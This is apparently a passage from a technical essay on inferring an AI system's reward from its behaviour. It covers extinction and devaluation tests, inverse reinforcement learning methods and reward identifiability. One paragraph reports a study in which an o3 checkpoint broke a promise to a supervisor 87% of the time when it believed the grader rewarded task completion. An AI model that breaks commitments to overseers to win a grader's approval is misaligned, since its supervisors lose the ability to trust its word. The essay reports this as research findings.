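When a reward in the prompt changes what a model does next, the model still has a working reward signal even though its weights are fixed, at least until someone clears the prompt. Rewards can also act on a frozen model from outside. *TextualRL* (2026) describes a method that uses task rewards to edit the text given to a frozen agent. The editing process learns, so the system has stopped learning only if we don't count that process as part of it.

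### Evidence other than behaviour

Even when learning is off and the prompt contains no rewards, an investigator may have evidence besides the system's behaviour. Training records are the best evidence of the training signal. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. This linked the habit to the personality, but the explanation came from the training scores. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the personality tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures than for other answers to the same problem.

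But records of the reward signal do not show how the system behaves after training. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data and suggests that training on text written by models helped the habit spread, so someone with only a log of GPT-5.5's rewards might have missed it.

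The order of training matters as well. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines agents trained on one goal and then another. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and valued the second goal's other features much less than they would have without the overlap. Two agents could therefore receive the same signal in their last stage of training and still pursue different things afterwards.

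A reward model is a network that scores outputs during training. If it has been stored, it can show how training would have scored outputs that never occurred, so it too is evidence about the training signal. A critic's estimates of future reward need not match what the policy pursues, as the CoinRun experiments showed.

Evidence about an internal objective has to come from the system's internals or from tests of how it chooses. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu and Yuksekgonul, 2026) identifies a small set of neurons whose activity predicts the value of a model's current state, and others that track temporal-difference errors. It also gives causal evidence that the value neurons encode information related to reward. But a model can predict whether its answer will be right without using that prediction to choose the answer. These neurons would be part of an internal objective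 only if the model used them to select its actions.

A simple planner's objective may be directly readable. The robot that plans with a stored map and a rule about what each room is worth keeps planning this way after all learning has stopped, and an engineer could read the rule without watching the robot move. Step 4 is false of this robot's internal objective.

Step 4 is right only about the implicit reward, which is by definition a way of explaining behaviour. Even then, an observer with access to a frozen model can give it any input and compute the probability of each response, without waiting for it to act.

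### Withdrawing the reward

Animal psychologists have long had to work out whether an animal's behaviour depends on current or past rewards. One test is extinction, in which the experimenter withdraws the reward and watches whether the behaviour fades. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice took about nine sessions to learn a response that earned a reward, and about twelve to give it up after the experimenters stopped the reward. The mice responded more again when the experimenters restored some of the reward, so extinction had not simply erased what they had learned.

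Behaviour can also fade when the reward keeps coming but no longer works as a reward. *Extinction of an instrumental running response in rats* reports an experiment with four groups of ten rats, which ran down an alley for food. Half of the rats were hungry during training. The experimenters then tested all the rats when they were full, with ten pellets at the end of the alley. The rats that had trained hungry ran faster at first, but slowed over repeated trials towards the speed of the others.

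A frozen network would not slow down when reward is withdrawn, provided that the withdrawal did not alter its inputs. But a machine that keeps behaving the same way may still be learning. If every reward falls to 0, neither the basic policy-gradient step nor GRPO changes the network, because both multiply their updates by 0. Withdrawing all reward discourages a response only if the learning rule compares the reward with an earlier expectation, as the settled robot's rule did. For policy-gradient and GRPO learners, a better test is to reverse the rewards, so that previously successful answers score 0 and some previously unsuccessful ones score 1. A system that is still learning should then change, as long as it still produces both kinds of answer.

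### Changing what the outcome is worth

Extinction shows whether behaviour depends on continuing reward, but not whether the animal acts for the sake of the outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested this in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for by making them ill after they ate it. A control group acquired an aversion to the free food instead. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but gave them no food for doing so.

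The rats that had become averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls. No food arrived during the test, so they could not have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. A general dislike of food did not explain the difference either, because later tests confirmed that the controls' aversion was about as strong. The rats' pressing depended on what they had learned about the food's current value.

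Other animals have failed the same kind of test. The mice in the addiction study ate less of a food that had made them ill, but pressed the lever for it as often as before. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats while pressing produced no pellets, but less once it produced them again. They had kept pressing because of past reinforcement, but they could still learn from new outcomes.

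An animal may also need to experience an outcome's new value before acting on it. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* reports that rats that were no longer very hungry pressed less in the test only if they had previously eaten the pellets in that state. The size of this effect depended on how much they had been trained.

These experiments suggest different predictions for a frozen network that does not plan, a learner that relies on stored action values, and a planner with fixed weights:

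| System | Reward withdrawn | Outcome devalued, none delivered | Devalued outcome delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |
| Continuing learner | Usually fades | No immediate effect of devaluation | Changes with experience |
| Fixed planner | Carries on, unless it detects that the outcome no longer follows | Changes at once, if the new value reaches its objective | Changes once the new value reaches its objective |

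*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) provides some support for the first row. It tests trained game-playing agents on simplified versions of their games. Their performance fell across a set of 32 variations of 17 games, and they kept using shortcuts they had learned in training.

To test planners, van Seijen and colleagues adapted the devaluation experiment for machines. An agent learns to reach two exits at opposite ends of a grid, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.97, a delay of about 23 steps halves a reward's value, so the agent should head for the larger reward from almost anywhere. The experimenters then cut that reward to 1, but let the agent discover this only in a small area around the exit, which it could not leave without ending the episode. They then put the agent back in the middle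 of the grid. A planner that recalculated all its values from a learned model immediately went to the other exit. Learners without a model needed more training to switch.

But having a model does not guarantee success. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) studied a planner that updated only the value of its current position. It learned the new reward near the exit, but its values elsewhere were out of date. Another planner predicted two steps ahead at a time, on the assumption that it would keep following its old policy. After the reward changed, both mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. Wan and colleagues also found that PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known deep-learning planners, adapted poorly. A system can therefore fail a devaluation test even though it computes an explicit objective.

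A system can also pass without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses the successor representation, which stores how often a system expects to visit each state, with later visits discounted. For the robot starting in A, the totals are 1 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying these by the rewards of 0 and 1 and adding the results gives V(A) = 1. If the rewards change, the same totals give the new values without any search. But the totals would be wrong if the door started leading somewhere else. Changing the environment can therefore distinguish this method from planning with an up-to-date map.

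For language models, the nearest equivalent is the study of reward-seeking by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on documents describing opposite preferences. In the first set, the grader rewarded completing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the second set, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training, the copy trained on the first set broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

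The documents changed which action would win the grader's approval, not how much that approval was worth, so this is not quite devaluation. They also changed the model's weights, though without rewarding it for keeping or breaking promises. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not explain such a large gap. The late checkpoint's choice depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward, but the test cannot show whether the checkpoint valued that approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

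## How does inverse reinforcement learning get from behaviour to a reward?

To look for a system's implicit reward in its behaviour, an observer also needs a description of the environment and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a reward function would lead the system to act. One such model is perfect optimisation. A behavioural model takes a reward function and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, searching for a reward function whose policy matches the behaviour. An observer who has only a log of actions searches for a reward function that makes those actions likely.

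Inferring a reward from behaviour is harder than working out behaviour from a reward, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. For the two-room robot, a short calculation shows that a reward of 1 in B leads to the policy "go to B and stay there". A reward of 100 in B would lead to the same policy, so the policy alone can't show which reward produced it. A method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit, as well as a behavioural model.

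Computer scientists usually trace the inverse reinforcement learning problem to Russell's (1998) *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They hoped to help machines learn skills from demonstrations, and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

Economists had started earlier. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. According to Iskhakov's notes on the model, each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and replacing the engine. A new engine is expensive now but saves on repairs later, so a sensible choice depends on future costs as well as this month's. The case was simple enough to show how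 to estimate the costs behind a series of decisions. Economists call models of this kind dynamic discrete choice models.

### Rewards that make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell assumed that the system chooses perfectly. In the simplest case, the observer knows the whole policy and the reward depends only on the current state. Every action available in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so actions differ in value only because of the states they lead to. A policy is optimal if, in every state, its action leads on average to at least as much future value as any other action.

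Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write this as a set of inequalities. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the system follows its policy, and Pₐ the table when it takes action a instead. The values satisfy V = R + γPV, so V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

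Each row gives one inequality for one state, and R is the only unknown.

For the robot that goes to B and stays there, let x be the reward for a step that begins in A and y the reward for a step that begins in B. With γ = 0.5, V(B) = 2y and V(A) = x + y. In both rooms the robot's action leads to B and the alternative leads to A, so both inequalities reduce to 2y ≥ x + y, or y ≥ x. If the robot chooses perfectly, we can infer nothing else about a reward of this form from its policy. The designer's values, x = 0 and y = 1, satisfy this condition, but so do x = y = 5 and x = y = 0, both of which would make every policy optimal.

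To rule out such empty answers, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that give the policy's action a large margin over the next-best action, summed over all states. They also favour simple rewards by subtracting a penalty of λ times the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which tends to push many of them to zero. The rewards need upper and lower limits, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten would multiply the margin by ten. The result is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves reliably.

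The robot's margin in each room is V(B) − V(A) = y − x, so the programme maximises

2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|).

If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and λ is less than 2, the answer is −1 in A and 1 in B. If λ is more than 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the answer is 0 in both rooms. If the observer believes rewards cannot be negative and limits them to between 0 and 1, a λ below 2 gives 0 in A and 1 in B, which is what the designer wrote. The robot's behaviour is the same in all three cases.

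Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid in which 10% of moves went in a random direction. Given the complete optimal policy, the method took 1.65 seconds to find a reward whose cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85. A perfect match in pattern would score 1, and a random reward would score about 0. The best policy for the recovered reward chose the same action as the original policy in 94% of states. The inequalities require the original policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so in the other 6% of states the two policies' actions should be tied, or nearly tied within the solver's numerical error.

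The method does badly when no single reward of the chosen form explains the behaviour. Suppose the robot patrols, switching rooms at every step. Leaving A implies that B is worth at least as much as A, and leaving B implies that A is worth at least as much as B. Only equal rewards fit, and the penalty reduces them to zero. A reward for switching would explain the patrol, but a reward that depends only on which room the robot is in cannot express it. Zhu and colleagues warn that an answer of zero is likely whenever a demonstrator moves between conflicting subgoals. They divide the record into stretches and infer a separate reward for each, which requires knowing where each subgoal begins and ends.

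Listing a reward for every state is also impractical in a large environment. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that when Ng and Russell had only sampled trajectories, they described the reward as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. The problem is then to find one weight per feature.

### Matching feature counts

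Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to find a policy that performs as well as the demonstrator's, which is easier than recovering the true reward. Their method treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, so the expected return is the same weighted sum of the features' discounted counts. A feature's discounted count is the sum of its values over time, with later values discounted. If the features show which room the robot is in, the counts are the totals that the successor representation stores: 1 for A and 1 for B when the robot starts in A, goes to B and stays. Two policies with the same counts earn the same return under every possible set of weights, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's counts also matches its performance, without knowing which weights are correct.

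The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick any policy and calculate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If this margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Suppose the first policy is never to move. Starting from A, its counts are 2 for A and 0 for B, compared with the demonstrator's 1 and 1. The demonstrator spends less time in A and more in B, so the widest margin comes from a negative weight on A and an equal positive weight on B. The best policy for those weights is to go to B and stay. Its counts match the demonstrator's exactly, so the algorithm stops.

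Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also calculate how many demonstrations are enough. With k features, matching the demonstrator's return to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires no more than

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

trajectories. For the two rooms, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 7,000. The formula has to cover the worst case, whereas one trajectory would be enough for a robot that always does the same thing. If the true reward includes something that the features leave out, the performance guarantee weakens in proportion to the size of the omission.

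The guarantee does not cover the reward itself. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover it, although they call step 2 an inverse reinforcement learning step. The resulting behaviour also does not have to resemble the demonstrator's. The patrolling robot, starting in A, has discounted counts of 4/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A second robot also starts in A, but rolls a die once before moving. On a 5 or 6 it stays in A for ever, and otherwise it goes to B and stays there. This robot never patrols, but its expected counts are also 4/3 and 2/3, so it earns the same expected return as the patroller under every reward based on rooms.

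### Maximum entropy and the soft-optimal policy

Many policies can share the same feature counts. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposes choosing the most random of them, as measured by entropy. For a choice with probabilities π(a), entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is 0 if one action is certain and about 0.69 if two actions are equally likely. Choosing the policy with the highest entropy avoids assuming any regularity in the behaviour that the counts do not require.

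The standard way to solve a problem like this is to attach a weight θ to each feature and turn the matching requirement into a reward or penalty. For fixed weights, the best policy is then the one that maximises the expected discounted total of

θ · features + entropy of the action choice.

Gleave and Toyer derive the method this way and note that the weights, introduced to enforce the match, act as a reward function. The model describes a system that maximises this reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

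What does such a system do? Call the long-run value of each action Q(s, a), now including future entropy bonuses. In a given state, the system chooses probabilities π(a) to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(s, a) − Σ π(a) log π(a).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another makes no difference, so Q(s, a) − log π(a) must be the same for every action. Call this common value V(s). Then

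π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This is the soft-optimal policy. Its probabilities have to add up to 1, which determines V, and Q follows from V at the next step:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = reward + γ × expected V(s′)

Together these are the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the largest Q instead of the log of the summed exponentials. The two values are close when one action is far better than the others, but when several actions are nearly as good as the best, the soft value is higher because the system gets a bonus for varying its choices.

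The weights still have to be fitted to the demonstrations. The model gives each observed action a log-probability of Q − V. Gleave and Toyer add these up along a demonstration, discounting later steps. Each Q contains γ times the next V, which cancels the V subtracted at the next step (exactly in a deterministic environment, and on average in a random one). What remains is

discounted reward along the demonstration − V(starting state).

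If a feature's weight goes up slightly, the first term rises in proportion to the feature's count in the demonstration. The second changes in proportion to the count that the model predicts. This is because the slope of V is the average slope of Q over the policy's actions, and the slope of Q is the feature's current value plus γ times the expected slope of the next V. Following this forward adds up the feature along the paths that the model expects. The gradient for each weight is therefore

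observed feature count − predicted feature count.

The algorithm alternates between solving the soft Bellman equation for the current weights and adjusting those weights. If the demonstrator spends more time in B than the model predicts, the weight on B goes up. When the predicted and observed counts match, the weights stop changing. The same calculation works if a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features, although the original argument from maximum entropy no longer applies.

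### One step on the two-room robot

The robot's reward has a single feature, which is 1 when a step begins in B and 0 otherwise, and its weight θ starts at 0. Neither room has any reward at this point, so the soft-optimal policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. Under this policy, the robot has a 0.5 probability of being in B at each step from the second onwards, so the predicted count is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 0.5. The demonstrator goes straight to B and stays there, so the observed count is 1. The gradient is the observed count minus the predicted count, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so with a learning rate of 1 the new weight is 0.5.

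For the next step, we need the new policy. The soft values of the two rooms differ by exactly θ, because both rooms offer the same two destinations and only B gives the reward θ. After discounting, the action that leads to B is better by 0.5θ, so in either room the robot takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5θ)). At θ = 0.5 this is about 0.56. The predicted count is also about 0.56, so the next gradient is about 0.44 and the weight rises to about 0.94.

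At the designer's own value, θ = 1, the model predicts that the robot will choose B only 62% of the time. The robot always chooses B, so the algorithm keeps raising the weight without end, because the predicted probability gets closer to 1 but never reaches it. The reported reward therefore depends on when the programmer halts the algorithm, or on an added penalty for large weights. If the robot had chosen B 90% of the time, the weight would have settled at about 4.39. The model fixes the strength of the randomness in advance, so a more consistent robot appears to have a larger reward.

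The choice of features matters just as much. For the patrolling robot, the same model exactly matches the observed count of 2/3 by predicting that the robot goes to B, or stays there, two thirds of the time. But the real robot leaves B at every opportunity, so the model's prediction for room B is badly wrong because it has no feature for switching.

Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to a road network with hundreds of thousands of states, using GPS records to infer drivers' route preferences. Their original formula gives each trajectory a probability that rises exponentially with its return. In a deterministic environment, this agrees with the soft-optimal policy. When outcomes are partly random, Gleave and Toyer warn, extending the formula in the obvious way makes it predict risk-seeking behaviour. Suppose one option pays 5 for certain, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1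 and −10 otherwise. The gamble's winning outcome gets a weight of 0.1 × exp(10), or about 2,200, compared with exp(5), or about 150, for the safe option. The formula therefore predicts that the system will gamble about 94% of the time, although the gamble loses 8 on average. Later versions, including the derivation given here, count only the entropy of the actions, and the resulting soft-optimal policy would almost never take this gamble.

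### Entropy bonuses and hidden shocks

Dynamic discrete choice explains variable behaviour without a bonus for randomness. In Rust's model, Zurcher always takes the best option, but he sees things the economist does not. Iskhakov notes that Zurcher observed many attributes of each bus, while the model includes only the main one. The economist represents everything else as a hidden shock, a random amount added to the payoff of each action.

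Economists usually draw the shocks from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. If an action has long-run value Q, the probability that its value plus the shock falls below some number z is exp(−exp(Q − z)). For independent shocks, the probability that every action falls below z is the product of these terms, which is

exp(−exp(−z) × Σ exp Q).

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by log Σ exp Q. The expected value of the best option is therefore log Σ exp Q, which is the soft value, plus a constant that is zero if the shocks average zero. A similar calculation shows that each action is best with probability exp(Q)/Σ exp Q, as in the soft-optimal policy.

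*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models have the same Q and the same policy whenever the shocks and the entropy bonus are on the same scale, so no record of states and actions, however long, can distinguish them. But they explain individual choices differently. With a reward of 1 in B, a robot in A stays put 38% of the time. The entropy model explains this as random variation, which engineers often treat as a mistake. Under the shock model, the robot had a good reason to stay each time, and an assistant that "corrected" it would make it worse off. To tell which model is right, an investigator would have to measure some of the hidden factors and see whether they predict the choices.

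The equivalence also depends on the shocks being independent from one step to the next. If Zurcher noticed a strange noise in a bus in May and did nothing, the noise would probably still be there in June, so the shocks in those two months would not be independent. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) argues that the two traditions share the soft Bellman equation with a standard route-choice model, but that a reward reproducing the routes people take today may still predict poorly what they would do after a toll or a road closure.

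The algorithm is also similar to maximum-entropy IRL. Rust's *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm* describes a method for finding the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. An inner loop solves the decision problem numerically for one set of parameters, and an outer loop adjusts them. The inner loop can be slow. Kang shows that each pass of the simplest solver multiplies the error by at most the discount rate γ. For the two-room robot, each pass at least halves the error. At a discount rate of 0.9999, it would take about 6,900 passes to guarantee the same reduction.

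Rust used that discount rate for Zurcher's monthly decisions and concluded that the data "clearly reject" the alternative that Zurcher ignored the future. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis and found two types of error. The p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if Zurcher had ignored the future, rose from 0.053 to 0.078, and neither figure is overwhelming evidence that he looked ahead. Most IRL methods take the discount rate as given, but Zurcher's records could barely distinguish a manager who looked years ahead from one who considered only the current month.

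### A distribution over rewards

The methods so far return one reward or one policy, without showing how many others would have done nearly as well. Ramachandran and Amir introduced a Bayesian method in 2007 that returns a probability for every reward under consideration. It starts with a prior, the probability the observer gives each reward before seeing any behaviour, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed actions under that reward. They assume this likelihood rises with exp(αQ), where Q is the ordinary optimal value and α expresses how reliably the system picks good actions.

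Suppose an observer initially considers three rewards for the robot equally likely: 1 in B, 1 in A, or 0 everywhere. The robot starts in A, switches, and then stays in B for three steps. If the reward is in B, each of these four actions is better than its alternative by 0.5. With α = 2, and with the probabilities in each room scaled to add up to 1, each action has probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. If the reward is in A, each action has probability 0.27, and if there is no reward, 0.5. The observer raises each of these probabilities to the fourth power and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives a probability of 81% for a reward in B, 18% for no reward, and 1.5% for a reward in A.

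An observer who thought the robot more reliable, with α = 10, would assign a 94% probability to a reward in B after seeing the same four actions. With more data, the two observers' estimates would eventually converge. But suppose the list had also included a reward of −1 in A and 0 in B. This is the designer's reward with 1 subtracted in both rooms, so it predicts the same behaviour. However long the robot runs, the ratio between the probabilities of these two rewards will stay the same as in the prior.

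Bayesian methods show this kind of uncertainty and let an observer use outside knowledge, for example that most states probably have no reward. They are computationally demanding because samplers, though they can avoid checking every possible reward, still have to solve a planning problem for each one they try. As of 2022, Gleave and Toyer knew of Bayesian methods being shown to work only in fairly simple settings, such as environments with a limited number of states, whereas maximum-entropy methods had already been used on simulated robots with continuous movements. Some of these maximum-entropy methods were adversarial, meaning that they train a reward to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's.

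### What comes from the data and what comes from the method

All four approaches use behaviour to narrow down the possible rewards and something else to choose among those that remain:

| Method | Taken from the behaviour | Supplied by the method or its user |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | The action taken in each state | Perfect optimisation, a preference for large margins and simple rewards, limits on the rewards |
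| Abbeel and Ng | Discounted feature counts | The list of features, weights chosen only to find a matching policy |
| Maximum entropy | Discounted feature counts | The list of features, the strength of the randomness, any penalty on large weights |
| Bayesian | The actions in the record | The prior, the reliability α |

More data cannot replace assumptions about the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that even if an observer knows a policy exactly and assumes it is soft-optimal, an unrestricted reward can always be set to the logarithm of each action's probability. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in every state, so V is 0 everywhere and the soft-optimal policy reproduces the original probabilities. Because this works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, a perfect fit is not evidence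 that the system was pursuing anything.

For the robot that chooses B 90% of the time, maximum entropy with one feature gives a reward of 4.39 for being in B. Using the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward instead gives −0.105 for any action that leads to B and −2.303 for any action that leads to A. Potential shaping turns one reward into the other, and both predict the same behaviour in these two rooms. But under the first, the robot leaves A because of the rewards it will get in B, while under the second it considers only the immediate reward for each move.

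## Which different rewards produce the same behaviour?

Many rewards would still fit a system's behaviour even if an observer knew its exact policy in every state, the exact environment and discount rate, and the correct behavioural model. A reward function R(s, a, s′) for the two-room robot consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of starting room, action and finishing room. The robot's policy contains only two, the probabilities of switching in A and in B. This gap grows quickly with the size of the environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that with n states and m actions, a noisy system's policy can reveal only n(m − 1) dimensions of the reward. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 300 dimensions out of 40,000.

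### Constants and scale

Adding the same number to every reward does not change the robot's behaviour. At γ = 0.5, an extra 5 per step adds 10 to the return of every possible sequence of moves, so the same sequence is still the best.

This works only if the process never ends. Suppose room A has an exit, and the robot earns nothing after leaving through it. The robot ignores the exit under the designer's reward. If we subtract 3 from the reward for every step inside the building, each step in B earns −2, so staying there forever is worth −4. Going back to A and out through the exit is worth −2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −3.5, so the robot leaves.

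Multiplying every reward by a positive number changes the behaviour of a soft-optimal system but not that of a perfect optimiser. The soft-optimal robot chooses B 62% of the time when the reward there is 1, and 99% of the time when it is 10. An observer can recover the scale of the reward only if they know how noisy the system is, because doubling both the reward and the noise leaves the behaviour unchanged.

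### Potential shaping

A less obvious change begins by giving each state a number Φ(s), its potential. Potential shaping then alters the reward for every transition:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the robot, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −2, with γ = 0.5. The potential then subtracts 1 from the reward whenever a step ends in B and adds 2 whenever a step begins there. The 2 comes one step after the 1, so discounting halves it and the two cancel.

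| Move | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 + 2 | 2 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | +2 | 3 |

The best policy under the rewards in the last column is still to go to B and stay there, although anyone reading them would probably conclude that the robot dislikes entering B and is keen to leave it. Staying in B for ever is now worth 4. From A, switching to B is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, and staying is worth 0.5. Leaving B is worth 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, which is less than staying because the robot gets the 3 only once and then gets −1 for coming back. In each room the better action is worth 0.5 more than the other, as it was under the original reward.

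Over a whole path, the potentials cancel. The changes to the discounted return add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Potential shaping changes the return of every path from the same starting state by the same amount. Adding 5 to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −10 in both rooms. It is no longer a special case when there is an exit, because Skalse and colleagues require a potential of 0 in any state that ends the process. Potential shaping was known before their work to preserve optimal policies in every environment, and they credit Ng, Harada and Russell with introducing it in 1999.

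Skalse and colleagues also prove that shaping leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. Their proof starts from the soft Bellman equation, in which E denotes the average over next states:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

Suppose Q solves this equation for the original reward. The claim is that Q(s, a) − Φ(s) solves it for the shaped reward.

1. Subtracting Φ(s′) from every action value in state s′ multiplies each exponential by exp(−Φ(s′)). This factor comes out of the sum, so the soft value becomes V(s′) − Φ(s′).
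2. With the shaped reward and this new soft value, the right-hand side is E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γV(s′) − γΦ(s′)]. The two γΦ(s′) terms cancel, which leaves Q(s, a) − Φ(s), as claimed.
3. No other solution exists. Passing two sets of action values through the right-hand side multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, as Kang shows. Two solutions would both come out unchanged, so the difference between them must be zero.
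4. The probability of an action is the exponential of its action value minus the soft value. Both have fallen by Φ(s), so the probability is the same as before.

### Redistribution over successor states

A policy depends only on an action's average reward over the possible next states. Suppose the robot's wheels slip on one switch in ten. The designer gives 0 for a switch from A, whether or not it succeeds. A different reward might give 1 for a success and −9 for a slip. Its average is also 0, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, so the robot behaves identically. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, after the usual symbol for the next state.

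Redistribution can also change the reward for transitions that never happen. If the wheels never slip in this building, the reward for slipping could be a million or minus a million, and we could not tell which from any behaviour there.

### What perfect and noisy behaviour reveal

Apart from shaping and redistribution, a soft-optimal policy hides nothing about the reward. Suppose R₁ and R₂ lead to the same soft-optimal policy. Then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂ for every action in every state. The soft Bellman equation gives the average reward for an action as Q − γE[V(s′)]. Writing Φ for V₁ − V₂ and subtracting one average reward from the other gives

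E[R₂] − E[R₁] = γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

On average over next states, R₂ is therefore a shaped version of R₁, and any remaining difference is redistribution.

The log-probability reward from the previous section fits this pattern. Its soft value is 0 everywhere, so Φ is the soft value under the other reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that fitting a policy directly to demonstrations by maximum likelihood is equivalent to a standard form of IRL restricted to log-probability rewards. Such a reward therefore contains no more information than a copy of the policy. The paper also extends the results on ambiguity from finite lists of states and actions to continuous ones.

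Skalse and colleagues prove that the same two changes to the reward, and no others, leave behaviour unchanged when the system is Boltzmann-rational, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model. Unlike a soft-optimal system, a Boltzmann-rational one values actions as if it would choose perfectly from then on.

Many more rewards fit the behaviour of a perfect optimiser. To build one, we can pick any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state s. We then set the reward for each optimal action so that reward plus γΨ(s′) averages Ψ(s). Every other action can have any reward that keeps this average below Ψ(s). Skalse and colleagues prove that these are exactly the rewards that fit, provided the system sometimes takes each optimal action. Without that condition, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any policy.

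For example, we could change the robot's reward for leaving B from 1 to −10. A perfect robot never leaves B, so its behaviour would not change. But the two rewards rank imperfect policies differently. A robot that starts in A and switches between A and B at every step earns 2/3 under the original reward and about −6.7 under the new one. A robot that never leaves A earns 0 under both, so switching is better than staying in A under the original reward but worse under the new one. This matters if an engineer uses the reward to train a learner that never quite reaches the best policy.

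A soft-optimal robot would reveal the difference. Under the original reward it leaves B 38% of the time, and under the new one almost never. Its mistakes show how much each action costs, because the soft-optimal formula can be turned round:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log(π(a | s) / π(b | s))

With probabilities of 62% and 38%, the difference is 0.5. A perfect optimiser shows only which action is better.

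| Change to the reward | Perfect optimiser | Noisy system, noise level known |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant, in a process that never ends | Hidden | Hidden |
| Multiply by a positive number | Hidden | Visible |
| Potential shaping | Hidden | Hidden |
| Redistribution over next states | Hidden | Hidden |
| Make a bad action worse | Hidden | Visible |

Noise also helps an observer who has only a record of actions, not the policy. A soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational system takes every available action some of the time, so it eventually visits every state it can reach. A perfect robot that starts in B never enters A, so the observer can't tell from its record what it would do there.

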